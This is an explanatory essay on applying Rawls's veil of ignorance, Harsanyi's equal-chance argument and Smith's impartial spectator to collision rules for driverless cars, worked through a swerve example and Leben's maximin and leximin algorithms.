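# The veil of ignorance and the impartial spectator in the design of autonomous machines

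## Why designers need a standpoint that favours no one

Autonomous machines carry out tasks without moment-to-moment human control. Self-driving cars are the most familiar example. They share the road with people whose interests can conflict, since a manoeuvre that spares a pedestrian may endanger a passenger. Designers have to decide in advance how the car will behave in such cases. Many philosophers and engineers working on this question turn to an impartial standpoint, an imagined position from which a person can judge a choice without favouring anyone it affects. The best-known versions are Adam Smith's impartial spectator and John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, described an informed and sympathetic onlooker with no stake in the matter, whose approval guides moral judgment. Rawls, writing in the twentieth, asked which rules people would choose if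 they did not know which of the people affected they would turn out to be.

Driverless cars are already a commercial service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It reports more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, though it paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets after California barred them in November, as Nusca (2026) explained in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record...* (2026). Waymo's own figures, which Nusca also gives, show 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers have, but some still happen. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision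 Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that even the most optimistic long-term forecasts put the reduction in accidents at no more than 90 per cent. They expected serious collisions to continue, especially while automated cars share the road with human drivers.

### Choosing before the emergency

A human driver in an emergency mostly reacts in half a second, and few people would treat that reaction as a considered policy. Most would make allowances for panic. A programmed response deserves no such allowance, because somebody had months to think about it. Evans and colleagues propose a system in which the human designers choose a moral principle and the car acts on it, without comparing principles itself. They call this a division of cognitive labour between designer and machine.

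The designer's choice also applies to a whole class of events. The same software can run in every car of a fleet, so a slight bias towards passengers, which in one driver would be a personal quirk, becomes a pattern across thousands of near misses and a few deaths. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, observed that such cars might follow moral rules more consistently than humans could, and suggested that this might even count against them.

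A driver who steers into a wall to miss a child risks their own body, but an engineer who programs a car to do the same risks the body of someone they will probably never meet. The engineer's employer also earns its money from passengers, while pedestrians have no contract with the company through which to object. This doesn't make it wrong to favour passengers, and Evans and colleagues think that passengers reasonably expect some partiality from a car that acts on their behalf. But a duty to customers is also good for sales, so a company that invokes one ought to be able to show that somebody who gained nothing by it would still see it as a duty.

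### The moral design problem and the trolley problem

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), the philosopher Geoff Keeling gave the name "moral design problem" to the question of which values a vehicle's decision-making algorithm ought to reflect. Researchers disagree about where the problem mainly arises. Some point to collisions in which the car will harm somebody whatever it does. Others point to ordinary driving, such as how hard a car should brake as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian may step out. Keeling's definition covers both, because in both cases the engineers build in some view of how much each person's safety is worth.

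Much of the discussion borrows its examples from the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may steer. But most people also think it would be plainly wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, though the numbers are the same. The trolley problem, in its basic form, is the problem of explaining this difference. Foot argued that the driver kills somebody either way, so the duty not to kill one yields to the stronger duty not to kill five, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die. A later variant challenges this explanation. A bystander can pull a switch that diverts the trolley from five people to one. If the bystander does nothing,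 five people die but the bystander has killed nobody, yet many people think pulling the switch is permissible.

Keeling gives four conditions for a trolley case involving a car. The car must take one of two actions, the consequences of each are known, each distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither satisfies the interests of all of them. Critics doubt that cases this tidy can guide the design of real vehicles. Keeling partly agrees. He thinks it is a mistake to turn such cases into instructions for the car to execute during a crash, because the car will seldom know as much as the instructions require. He wants an answer to the moral design problem to explain what makes an action right (harm, fairness, responsibility or something else), so that engineers, philosophers and others with a stake can apply that account to technical decisions. An impartial standpoint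 might serve either purpose, but only the crash instructions need numbers that the car can obtain in a fraction of a second.

### The swerve case

Philosophical Disquisitions, discussing a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, describes an example simple enough to test almost any rule on. A car with one passenger is travelling down a city street when four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car. The car cannot stop in time. It can either brake and stay on course, hitting the pedestrians, or swerve into a solid wall. We will call this the swerve case. The table gives each person's chance of survival.

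| Action | Passenger | Each of the four pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The figures are made up for illustration, although the post suggests that records of past accidents could supply real ones. The case differs from a strict trolley case in one respect, because the car's action determines only the chances of death, not who will die.

The passenger does far better if the car brakes, and each of the four pedestrians does far better if it swerves. If the five of them voted, swerving would win four to one, but only because of where each person was at the time. If the car had been carrying four passengers towards one pedestrian, braking would have won for equally poor reasons. A designer who wants a better basis for the decision needs a way to consider all five positions without occupying any of them.

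### Choosing in ignorance and judging as an onlooker

The proposals for doing so fall into two families. In the first, a person chooses from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place. They can know everything in the table and still not know whether they are the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Even a selfish person would then have to consider both columns, because either could be theirs. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both reasoned this way, though they disagreed about what such a person would choose.

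In the second family, a person judges as an onlooker who knows exactly who is in the car and who is in the road, can imagine what each of them faces, and will be unhurt whatever happens. Smith's spectator is an onlooker of this kind. The chooser behind the veil, by contrast, has a stake in the outcome but does not know which of the people involved they will be.

The two standpoints can go wrong in different ways. Someone behind the veil has to reason about a gamble with their own life, so the answer depends on how much risk they ought to accept. The veil can also hide facts that ought to count, such as who stepped out against the lights. An impartial spectator need not gamble and can consider such facts, but needs some other way to weigh one person's loss against another's. The spectator may also share the prejudices of the society they grew up in, and could care less about cyclists, for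 example, even with no stake in the collision.

People turn to these devices for more than one reason. One is that a designer may want an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes how social contract theories turn a question about what reasons people have into a question about what rules they would agree to, which looks easier to answer. This change connects ethics with the theory of rational choice, and such reasoning may produce a rule precise enough to program.

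A designer may instead already have a rule and want to justify it to the people who must live with it. The same entry offers a general scheme for doing this. Imagined choosers select a rule in a specified setting, and their choice gives real people a reason to endorse the rule and comply with it, but only to the extent that they can share the choosers' reasons. In the swerve case, the choosers are hypothetical road users behind the veil, and the real people are the passengers and pedestrians of an actual city.

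The most modest use of an impartial standpoint is to correct bias. People who do well under existing arrangements tend to favour them, as Philosophical Disquisitions explains in its account of Rawls, while people who do badly want to renegotiate. The veil is a way to set both tendencies aside. Evans and colleagues raise a further worry for car designers, that human behaviour is poor material for training a machine because it contains so much prejudice, ignorance and egoism. Yet they warn against ignoring public opinion, since the hoped-for benefits of automated cars depend on wide adoption. They suggest that ignoring it might produce what Leben calls a "morally superior robot villain".

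Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Two engineers might set aside all self-interest and still disagree about whether four lives outweigh one, so correcting for bias would not have given them an answer. Or a procedure might give a definite answer without justifying it to the people concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with religion. If perfectly rational and informed choosers would hold no religious beliefs, they would have no interest in protecting religious freedom, and their conclusions would be of little use to a society full of believers. Similarly, a passenger who dreads being killed by their own car may not see their concerns reflected in an imagined chooser who regards one death as much like another.

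### Agreements that nobody made

A passenger may accept terms of service before getting into a robotaxi, but a pedestrian crossing the street has not agreed to anything. If a collision rule's authority depended on actual consent, designers would need consent from everyone who walks near a road, which they cannot get.

Political philosophers have long faced this difficulty. Social contract theories hold that the rules of a society are legitimate if its members have agreed to them, but David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that our ancestors' consent does not bind us. Most later theorists turned from actual agreement to hypothetical agreement, meaning what people would agree to under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* credits Ronald Dworkin with the objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. In his example, somebody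 who would have sold a painting cheaply on Monday, before learning its value, has no obligation to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

The usual reply accepts that imaginary agreements do not bind anyone, and holds that modern contract theories do not claim they do. On this view, the theories appeal to people's reason, and the contract is a thought experiment for finding out what reasons people have. Suppose that a hospital ward draws up a rule for sharing out holiday shifts before anyone knows who will have small children that year. A nurse who joins later and draws Christmas Day never promised to follow the rule. But the nurse can see that nobody could have shaped it to suit themselves, and that somebody who might have ended up in any position on the ward had grounds to accept it. This is a reason to go along with the rule, though other considerations could outweigh it. Its strength depends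 on the conditions under which the rule was made. If the people who wrote the rule knew who had children, or gave no thought to people who live far away, the reason weakens or disappears.

Polling the public would not give designers an impartial standpoint, because a poll records what people prefer given their present positions and loyalties. Someone who expects to spend more time in robotaxis than on foot, for example, may prefer rules that favour passengers over pedestrians. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract, no prominent theorist thinks a survey of actual attitudes settles questions of justification. A designer can learn from a poll whether the public will tolerate a rule, but not whether the people it disadvantages have a reason to accept it.

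### Contractarians and contractualists

Philosophers who rely on hypothetical agreement differ over what could give it moral authority. Contractarians derive rules from what self-interested people would agree to, while contractualists derive them from what people could justify to one another as moral equals. Contractarianism descends from Thomas Hobbes, and its leading modern figure is David Gauthier, who tried to show that it is rational to be moral even for people who care nothing about morality as such. Contractualism descends from Immanuel Kant, and its standard examples are Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Writers on automated cars do not always make this distinction. Evans and colleagues, for instance, write of "Rawlsian contractarianism".

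The confusion is understandable, because the people behind Rawls's veil also pursue their own interests. But his theory is contractualist because he imposes the veil on the grounds that he thinks fairness between equals requires it. Nobody has to be persuaded that accepting it will benefit them. Gauthier's bargainers, by contrast, have no veil and know exactly what they own and what they can do.

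In the swerve case, a contractarian has to show every party that accepting the rule is to their advantage. Somebody in the collision is about to lose nearly everything, so the advantage must come from having the rule in force over a lifetime of riding and walking. That may persuade a person who does both. It is harder to persuade someone who will never get into a driverless car, and harder still to say what such a person brings to the bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have long complained that contractarianism threatens to leave out anyone who can neither contribute to cooperation nor disrupt it, including severely disabled people and the global poor. A contractualist owes the pedestrian a justification regardless of what the pedestrian has to offer. But contractualism starts from the assumption that the pedestrian counts as an equal, so the contract cannot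 be used to justify that assumption to an executive who asks why the company should accept it.

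## The veil of ignorance and two rules chosen behind it

Contractualists begin by assuming that people are moral equals. To find out which principles follow from that assumption, Rawls imagined people choosing principles under fair conditions, a situation he called the original position. The veil of ignorance, which hides the choosers' identities from them, is only one part of it. Rawls also had to specify who the choosers are, what they want and what options they have. Harsanyi used a similar veil, but he made different assumptions about the rest and arrived at a different rule.

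### Who chooses and what they want

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) calls the choosers "the parties". Their one task is to agree on principles for the basic institutions of their society, such as its constitution and economic system. The agreement must be unanimous and permanent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose from a list of theories from the history of political philosophy rather than drafting principles themselves. They compare the theories in pairs until one survives. The list includes egoism, several kinds of utilitarianism (which ranks institutions by the total or average well-being they produce) and Rawls's own two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and the right to take part in politics. The second allows social and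 economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle.

Each party tries to do as well as possible in absolute terms. They feel no affection or rancour towards one another, and no envy, so none would accept a loss just to see others lose too. Rawls compares them to players who want as many points as they can get and do not care who wins. In later work he described them as trustees, each looking after a particular citizen's interests.

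The parties behind the veil do not know their own religion, tastes or ambitions, so Rawls has them pursue primary goods, which are useful to people whatever their plans turn out to be. These goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and what he calls the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that assure people that they and their projects matter. The parties assume that they want more of these goods rather than less. In the swerve case, the obvious counterpart is survival, since people have to be alive to carry out any plan.

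The parties can't bargain for terms that favour them, because none of them knows which terms those are. They also share the same information and motives, so any argument that convinces one will convince them all. Rawls concludes that a single person, picked at random, can stand for the whole group. An engineer working alone can therefore enter the original position by setting aside any argument that depends on knowing who they are. Rawls accepts that real people will do this imperfectly.

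Rawls also requires the principles to be public. A car company reasoning in this way could not choose a collision rule that it planned to keep secret from pedestrians.

### How much the veil hides

Rawls's parties do not know their class, wealth, talents, intelligence or physical strength. They do not know what they value, whether they are cautious or bold by temperament, which generation they belong to, or how rich their society is. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and social organisation, because they need these to predict how a set of principles would work.

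The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a thick veil. A thin veil, such as Harsanyi's, hides only the chooser's own identity, so the chooser knows everybody's circumstances and desires but not which of these people they will be. A chooser behind a thick veil has no evidence about how likely they are to end up poor, because they cannot count how many people are rich and how many are poor, as a chooser behind a thin veil can.

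Rawls hid so much from the choosers because people's desires depend partly on the institutions they grew up with, and he wanted to judge those institutions without relying on desires they had produced. In a segregated society, for example, a chooser who gave equal weight to everybody's existing preferences would have to count racist ones. The same problem could arise on the roads. Pedestrians in a city that has favoured drivers for decades may have learned to expect very little, and a chooser who tried to satisfy their existing preferences would give them very little.

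The swerve case cannot be considered behind a thick veil, because the chooser has to know that it involves one passenger and four pedestrians, and what each of them can expect if the car brakes or swerves. Rawls's parties would not even know whether their society had cars. Anyone who asks what people behind a veil would choose in a collision is therefore using a thinner veil than Rawls's. This includes Leben, who bases his collision algorithm on Rawls's reasoning.

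### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his version in the 1950s, shortly before Rawls's first papers on the subject. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) explains it with the example of a rich man who prefers capitalism because he would be a minor official at best under socialism. This is a personal preference, but it would become a moral judgment if he compared the two systems as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in either.

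The argument then takes only a few steps. Suppose that a society has N people, and let U₁ stand for the well-being, or utility, of the first person under some arrangement, U₂ for that of the second, and so on. The chooser has a chance of 1/N of being each of them. To find the expected utility of the arrangement, the chooser multiplies each utility by the chance of receiving it and adds up the results:

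(1/N)U₁ + (1/N)U₂ + … + (1/N)U_N = (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N)/N

The right-hand side is the society's average utility. A chooser who does not know their place in the society and wants the best prospects for themselves will therefore follow a utilitarian rule and pick the arrangement with the highest average, even if they care about nobody else.

Rawls goes through the same algebra in his book and accepts it, but he objects to the equal-chance assumption. It relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats several possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence about which is true. Rawls thinks this is too weak a basis for such an important decision, because no known fact about society supports the figure of 1/N.

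Harsanyi defends the principle, but he also suggests that the assumption may simply express the moral idea that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset. On this reading, 1/N needs no evidence because it is not a forecast. Hübner and White (2018) draw a similar contrast in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. They point out that Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral constraint, whereas Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who use nearly the same argument for cars, treat it as a fact about real road users. These road users cannot foresee their place in a future accident.

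The chooser also has to compare people's utilities. Harsanyi thinks this means imagining oneself in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes. To judge whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, for instance, one has to consider whether the students like fish. Rawls doubts that the sum of these utilities means much. People normally judge their prospects by their own aims, but Harsanyi's chooser has no aims of their own and adds up numbers that come from many people's aims.

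This difficulty is easy to miss in the swerve case, because the table contains only chances of survival and nearly everyone wants to survive. It would return if a designer had to compare a death with a spinal injury, or a young person's death with a very old person's. If every survival counts as 1 and every death as 0, average utility equals the average chance of survival. This is (0.99 + 4 × 0.05)/5, or 0.238, for braking and (0.01 + 4 × 0.99)/5, or 0.794, for swerving, so the equal-chance chooser swerves.

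Swerving also reduces the expected number of deaths from 3.81 to 1.03, so if deaths are the only harm that counts, the equal-chance chooser is minimising harm. The choice depends on how many people are in the road. With only one pedestrian, the averages would be 0.52 for braking and 0.50 for swerving, and the chooser would brake.

### Rawls's argument for maximin

Under maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is best, regardless of the averages. In one of Rawls's examples, a person must choose among three gambles without knowing which result will occur. The first could lose $700, gain $800 or gain $1,200. The second could lose $800, gain $700 or gain $1,400. The third would gain $500, $600 or $800. A person following maximin would choose the third because its worst result is a gain of $500, while each of the others could lose money. Someone who thought the three results equally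 likely and wanted the highest average would also choose the third, which gains about $633 on average, compared with about $433 for each of the others. But if the first gamble's top prize were $3,000, its average would rise to about $1,033, and a person following maximin would still choose the third.

Rawls suggests that the parties would choose principles for their society as if an enemy were going to assign them their place in it, though they do not believe such an enemy exists. He grants that maximin is usually a poor rule for deciding under uncertainty and argues only that it becomes reasonable when three conditions hold together.

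One condition is that the chooser cannot reliably estimate the odds. The thick veil is meant to ensure this. Rawls adds that the parties have to justify their choice to their descendants, and should be more reluctant to take risks on their descendants' behalf than on their own.

Another reason to use maximin is that it secures a minimum the chooser can live with, so they care little about getting more. Rawls thinks his two principles offer such a minimum because they protect everyone's liberties and provide an adequate standard of living. He argues that a person who would risk the freedom to practise their religion for a chance of greater wealth does not take their religion seriously.

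The remaining condition is that the alternatives could have intolerable results. A society that maximised average utility might have reason to restrict some people's liberty severely, or even to enslave them, if this benefited others enough. Rawls does not need to show that this would happen, because he thinks the parties would be unwise to risk it when they could choose his principles, which rule it out.

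Rawls rejects the common criticism that his argument assumes the parties are timid, since they do not know their own attitudes to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their caution to buying health or home insurance, which sensible people do whether or not they are timid. It adds that even someone who loves gambling has reason to be careful, because they might otherwise be born into a repressive society where they have no chance to gamble.

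In the swerve case, the worst position is that of a pedestrian with a 0.05 chance of survival if the car brakes, and that of the passenger with a 0.01 chance if it swerves. Under maximin, the car should therefore brake.

| Action | Average chance of survival | Worst chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.238 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.794 | 0.01 |
| Rule's choice | Swerve | Brake |

### Whether the argument holds for a car

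The car has estimated everybody's chance of survival, so a chooser who can see its table knows those odds. The chooser still has no evidence about how likely they are to be the passenger. A designer might try to supply that evidence from travel surveys, for example, which could show how much time people spend in cars and on foot.

Rawls discusses a related idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. If a government makes many small, independent decisions, and people move between social positions at random, maximising utility each time will probably serve everyone best in the long run. Rawls replies that society does not work like this. Removing a tariff on imported food, for example, could permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. Roads come closer to Edgeworth's assumptions, because most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. But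 someone who cannot afford robotaxis will nearly always be on foot, and later decisions cannot compensate a person who dies in a collision.

The odds are therefore only partly known. This may weaken the argument for maximin only slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the unknown odds a minor role and relied mainly on the claims that maximin guarantees an acceptable minimum and that the alternatives risk intolerable outcomes.

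These conditions cause the trouble in a collision. The minimum that maximin secures in the swerve case is a 5 per cent chance of survival. Nobody would find this acceptable, and everyone would care about raising it to 99 per cent. Swerving does have an intolerable outcome, the passenger's 1 per cent, but a pedestrian's 5 per cent is hardly better. Rawls's parties can refuse to gamble because they have a safe option, which the chooser in the swerve case lacks.

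Rawls also asks the parties not to make agreements they would find too hard to keep, a consideration he calls the strains of commitment. It does not help much in choosing between the two rules either, because both require somebody to accept a very high chance of death.

Some collisions would meet Rawls's conditions better. Suppose that braking gave all five people a 0.95 chance of survival, and that swerving gave the same chances as before. Braking would then secure a reasonable minimum, and each pedestrian could gain only 0.04 from swerving, which would leave the passenger almost certain to die. Maximin looks sensible here. But the equal-chance chooser would brake too, since the average chance of survival is 0.95 for braking and 0.794 for swerving. This fits Harsanyi's view that maximin leads to reasonable choices only when they are roughly the same as those that maximise expected utility.

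### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi tests maximin on a person in New York who receives two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but the person would have to fly there, with a tiny chance of dying in a plane crash. Maximin requires them to take the New York job, however small that chance is and however much they prefer the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that a person who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

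He also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first bet, you are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, even if you never thought about probabilities. In the same way, someone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst case were certain or nearly certain. In the swerve case, only one of the five people is the passenger, but a person maximising their own chance of survival would brake only if they put their chance of being the passenger at about 49 per cent or more.

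Rawls would reply that the parties are declining to rely on an estimate, not using a hidden one. That fairly describes their thinking, but it does not answer Harsanyi's complaint about the results. Rawls himself gives an example that is awkward for maximin, in which one option pays either nothing or n dollars and the other pays either 1/n dollars or one dollar. Maximin favours the second option for every value of n. If n is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million dollars to guarantee a ten-thousandth of a cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even this could be rational if the chooser needed exactly that sum to stay alive.

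Rawls answers that such choices do not arise when people are designing institutions, because equal liberties, fair opportunities and a competitive economy keep people's prospects from diverging so widely for so little gain. Even if he is right about institutions, his answer does not apply to collisions, where speed and distance determine the chances of survival and can produce almost any combination of them. In the swerve case, a difference of 4 percentage points between the two worst positions determines the choice under maximin, even though each of the four pedestrians loses nearly as much from braking as the passenger gains.

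In Harsanyi's best-known example, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to treat the patient who would recover, because the drug would do much more good.

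Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and that he never meant it for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. He also called maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the standard that did not depend on the rule.

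Harsanyi called Rawls's reply about scale "singularly inept". He pointed out that a health service that allocates treatment among hundreds of thousands of people faces the doctor's choice on a larger scale. He asked whether Rawls believed that morality changed above a certain number of people.

Harsanyi was a little unfair here. Rawls can reply that he proposed his principles for the institutions that shape people's whole lives, and as a package in which liberties and opportunities come first. But this reply doesn't easily answer Harsanyi's health service example, since access to medicine surely shapes people's lives too.

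Programming maximin into a car is hard to justify whether Rawls or Harsanyi is right. If Rawls's restriction stands, his argument does not support using maximin in a collision, which looks much more like the doctor's decision than like the design of a constitution. If the restriction fails, Harsanyi's counterexamples apply. A designer could say that the rule is public policy because it governs a whole fleet, but this makes it resemble Harsanyi's health service example.

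Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about who could complain afterwards. Rawls thought a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replied that everyone except the worst-off person would have grounds to object, because their ancestors had sacrificed their interests to somebody else's. In the swerve case, the families of four pedestrians would make this complaint, asking why a gap between 1 and 5 per cent had counted for so much.

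### Caution and the choice of a rule

The two rules differ less when choosers are very cautious. Economists commonly measure a person's utility by which gambles they accept, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Rawls objects to using this measure in ethics because it reflects attitudes to gambling, which he thinks have no moral significance. Harsanyi answers that it shows how much people want things, since somebody who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must want the $1,000 very badly.

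On this measure, a cautious person gains little utility from extra wealth and loses a great deal from poverty. Rawls accepts that if people behind the veil were cautious enough, maximising average utility would in practice give nearly the same results as his difference principle, at least on economic questions.

This does not work in the swerve case, because wealth comes in many amounts but the case has only two final outcomes, survival and death. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five has a 23.8 per cent overall chance of survival if the car brakes and a 79.4 per cent chance if it swerves. Fear of death, however strong, is a reason to prefer swerving. Applying maximin directly to the final outcomes would produce a tie rather than favour braking, because death is the worst outcome of both actions.

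To conclude that the car should brake, the chooser has to compare the survival chances in each position without averaging across positions. This requires a view about how bad a position people may impose on one another, which is different from ordinary caution. It supports Moehler's argument in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that Rawls and Harsanyi were not really disagreeing about a technical point in decision theory. In Moehler's account, Rawls's model expresses the ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality.

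Hiding people's identities is therefore not enough to select a rule. Discussing Harsanyi's result in *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) points out that uncertainty about who one will be does not by itself give priority to the worst off, and that the conclusion depends on further assumptions about rational choice and risk. An engineer who does not choose these assumptions deliberately may inherit them from the usual tools. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that some researchers define an ideal artificial agent as one that maximises expected utility, and he expects it to be easier to align machines with moral theories that have the same structure. Harsanyi's rule fits such software well, but that does not give the passenger in the swerve case a reason to accept it.

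Some positions lie between the two rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Lara Buchak, who thinks that people behind the veil would give extra weight to the worst off, but not absolute priority. A simple rule of this kind would score each action by combining its average chance of survival with its worst one. If the two counted equally, braking would score 0.144 and swerving 0.402, so the car would swerve. The car would brake only if the worst chance had more than 93 per cent of the weight. A designer who thinks the car should brake needs a reason to give the worst position that much weight, other than ignorance of who will occupy it.

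## A collision rule that protects the person worst off

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, gives the worst position absolute priority. He assumes, as Rawls did, that self-interested people in the original position would use maximin, and he turns this rule into steps that a car could follow in an emergency, as an alternative to harm minimisation. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, keeps maximin and extends it to robots that rescue people, care for patients or use force. He also changes how the rule handles ties, which determines whether a car saves five people or tosses a coin.

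### From survival chances to a decision

The algorithm needs a list of the people at risk, a list of the actions open to the car, and a number showing how well each person does under each action. Leben calls the people "players", a term from game theory, and uses their chances of survival as the numbers. The swerve case has five players and two actions, so the car fills in a table of ten numbers. It then follows these steps, which Philosophical Disquisitions sets out in a slightly different form:

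1. Find the lowest survival chance under each action.
2. Compare these lowest chances and choose the action with the highest one.
3. If two or more actions tie, mask the tied number (that is, ignore it) and repeat the comparison with the numbers that remain.
4. If the actions still tie when no numbers remain, choose between them at random.

In the swerve case, the car brakes after one comparison, because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. It would brake whether swerving gave the pedestrians a 0.99 chance of survival or a 0.02 chance.

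Swapping two of the numbers reverses the decision, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out. Suppose the pedestrians have a 0.01 chance of surviving if the car hits them, and the passenger has a 0.05 chance of surviving a crash into the wall.

| Action | Passenger | Each of the four pedestrians | Worst chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.206 |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.802 |

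The car now swerves, though the stakes are almost the same in both cases. Swerving prevents nearly three deaths on average in each, so a car that minimised harm would swerve both times.

A real car could not easily measure such small differences. Leben suggests that it could estimate the harm to each person from the speed and angle of the impact, the person's protection, and their size and age if the car can detect them. It would then use records of past crashes to estimate the chance of surviving such an impact. If one in 100 similar people had survived, the car would put the chance at 1 per cent. But the difference between 1 and 5 per cent would then be one survivor rather than five among 100 victims, which could easily be due to luck. A car following maximin might hit four pedestrians because of a few lucky escapes in its records. An error of that size would not change the choice of a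 car that minimised harm, because its two options differ so much in total harm.

### The argument from cooperation

Leben accepts that Harsanyi's reasoning is sound if the chooser knows how many people occupy each position, so he prefers Rawls's thick veil, which hides the numbers. He also has an argument for maximin that does not start from the veil. He thinks our moral judgments evolved because self-interested creatures do better when they cooperate, and that we can therefore assess a moral theory by whether it produces cooperation. He treats the veil as a tool for this purpose, which puts him closer to contractarianism than Rawls was. Rawls imposed the veil for fairness between equals.

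Leben's main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In his version, Ethan and Sean each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only Ethan cheats, he gets 3 and Sean gets nothing. If only Sean cheats, he gets 1,000 and Ethan gets nothing. A utilitarian who adds up the payoffs will want Ethan to cooperate and Sean to cheat, because this produces the largest total. Under maximin, both should cooperate, because the worst-off player then gets 2, which is more than in any other outcome.

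This is a good reason to distrust simple addition when one person can exploit another. It applies less to collisions, where the people in danger cannot cooperate for everyone's benefit. A rule that required maximin wherever everyone could gain by cooperating, and minimised deaths everywhere else, would pass the same test. Leben wants one consistent principle for both kinds of case. That would make the theory tidier, but four pedestrians in danger could fairly ask for a better reason not to minimise deaths.

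### One death or five

Masking matters most when death is certain. Suppose braking will kill five pedestrians and spare the passenger, while swerving will kill the passenger and spare the pedestrians. The lowest survival chance is 0 for both actions, so they tie. The car could then strike out every 0, or only one 0 from each action.

| Masking method | Left for braking | Left for swerving | Decision |
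|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out every 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Coin toss |
| Strike out one 0 from each action | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Swerve |

If the car strikes out every 0, only survivors remain under both actions. The lowest remaining number is 1 for both, so the car strikes out every 1 as well, has nothing left to compare and tosses a coin. If it instead strikes out one 0 at a time, it follows leximin, which compares the worst-off person under each action, then the second worst-off, and so on. The second worst-off person dies if the car brakes and lives if it swerves, so the car swerves and saves the five.

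In his earlier paper, Leben meant the car to strike out every tied number, a method that the book calls Maximin+. He still believes that Rawls would have favoured this method, but he now recommends leximin.

His reason comes from an example in which one action gives three people payoffs of 1, 2 and 2, and another gives them 1, 1 and 2. The first is better for the second person and worse for nobody. But if we strike out every 1 and then every 2, the actions tie and we have to toss a coin. A rule that doesn't favor an improvement that makes nobody worse off fails Leben's own test of cooperation.

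Leximin never makes this mistake. It orders each action's payoffs from lowest to highest, compares the lists rank by rank, and selects the action with the higher payoff at the first rank where they differ. If one action is at least as good as another for everyone and better for somebody, its list is never lower at any rank and is higher at one or more, so leximin selects it over the other.

Maximin+ can also do worse than choosing at random. In another of Leben's examples, one action gives three people payoffs of 3, −8 and −8, and the other gives them −8, 2 and 8. Maximin+ strikes out every −8, which leaves 3 for the first action, and 2 and 8 for the second. Since 3 is higher than 2, it selects the first action, even though that action inflicts the worst loss on two people instead of one. Leximin selects the second action.

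Keeling (2017) raises a related objection to the original algorithm in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. When everyone's survival chances are fully known and saving one person conflicts with saving many, leximin requires saving the greater number rather than tossing a coin. The objection does not apply to the version in the book.

The argument for a coin toss is that it gives the passenger the same chance as everyone else, and nobody dies merely because more people were standing on the other side. But a pedestrian can object that a coin toss would also have been the right method if they had been alone in the road, so the other four lives make no difference to how the choice is made. Leben finds a similar complaint in Scanlon and thinks it is basically correct. He says that a larger number of equal losses is worse than a smaller number.

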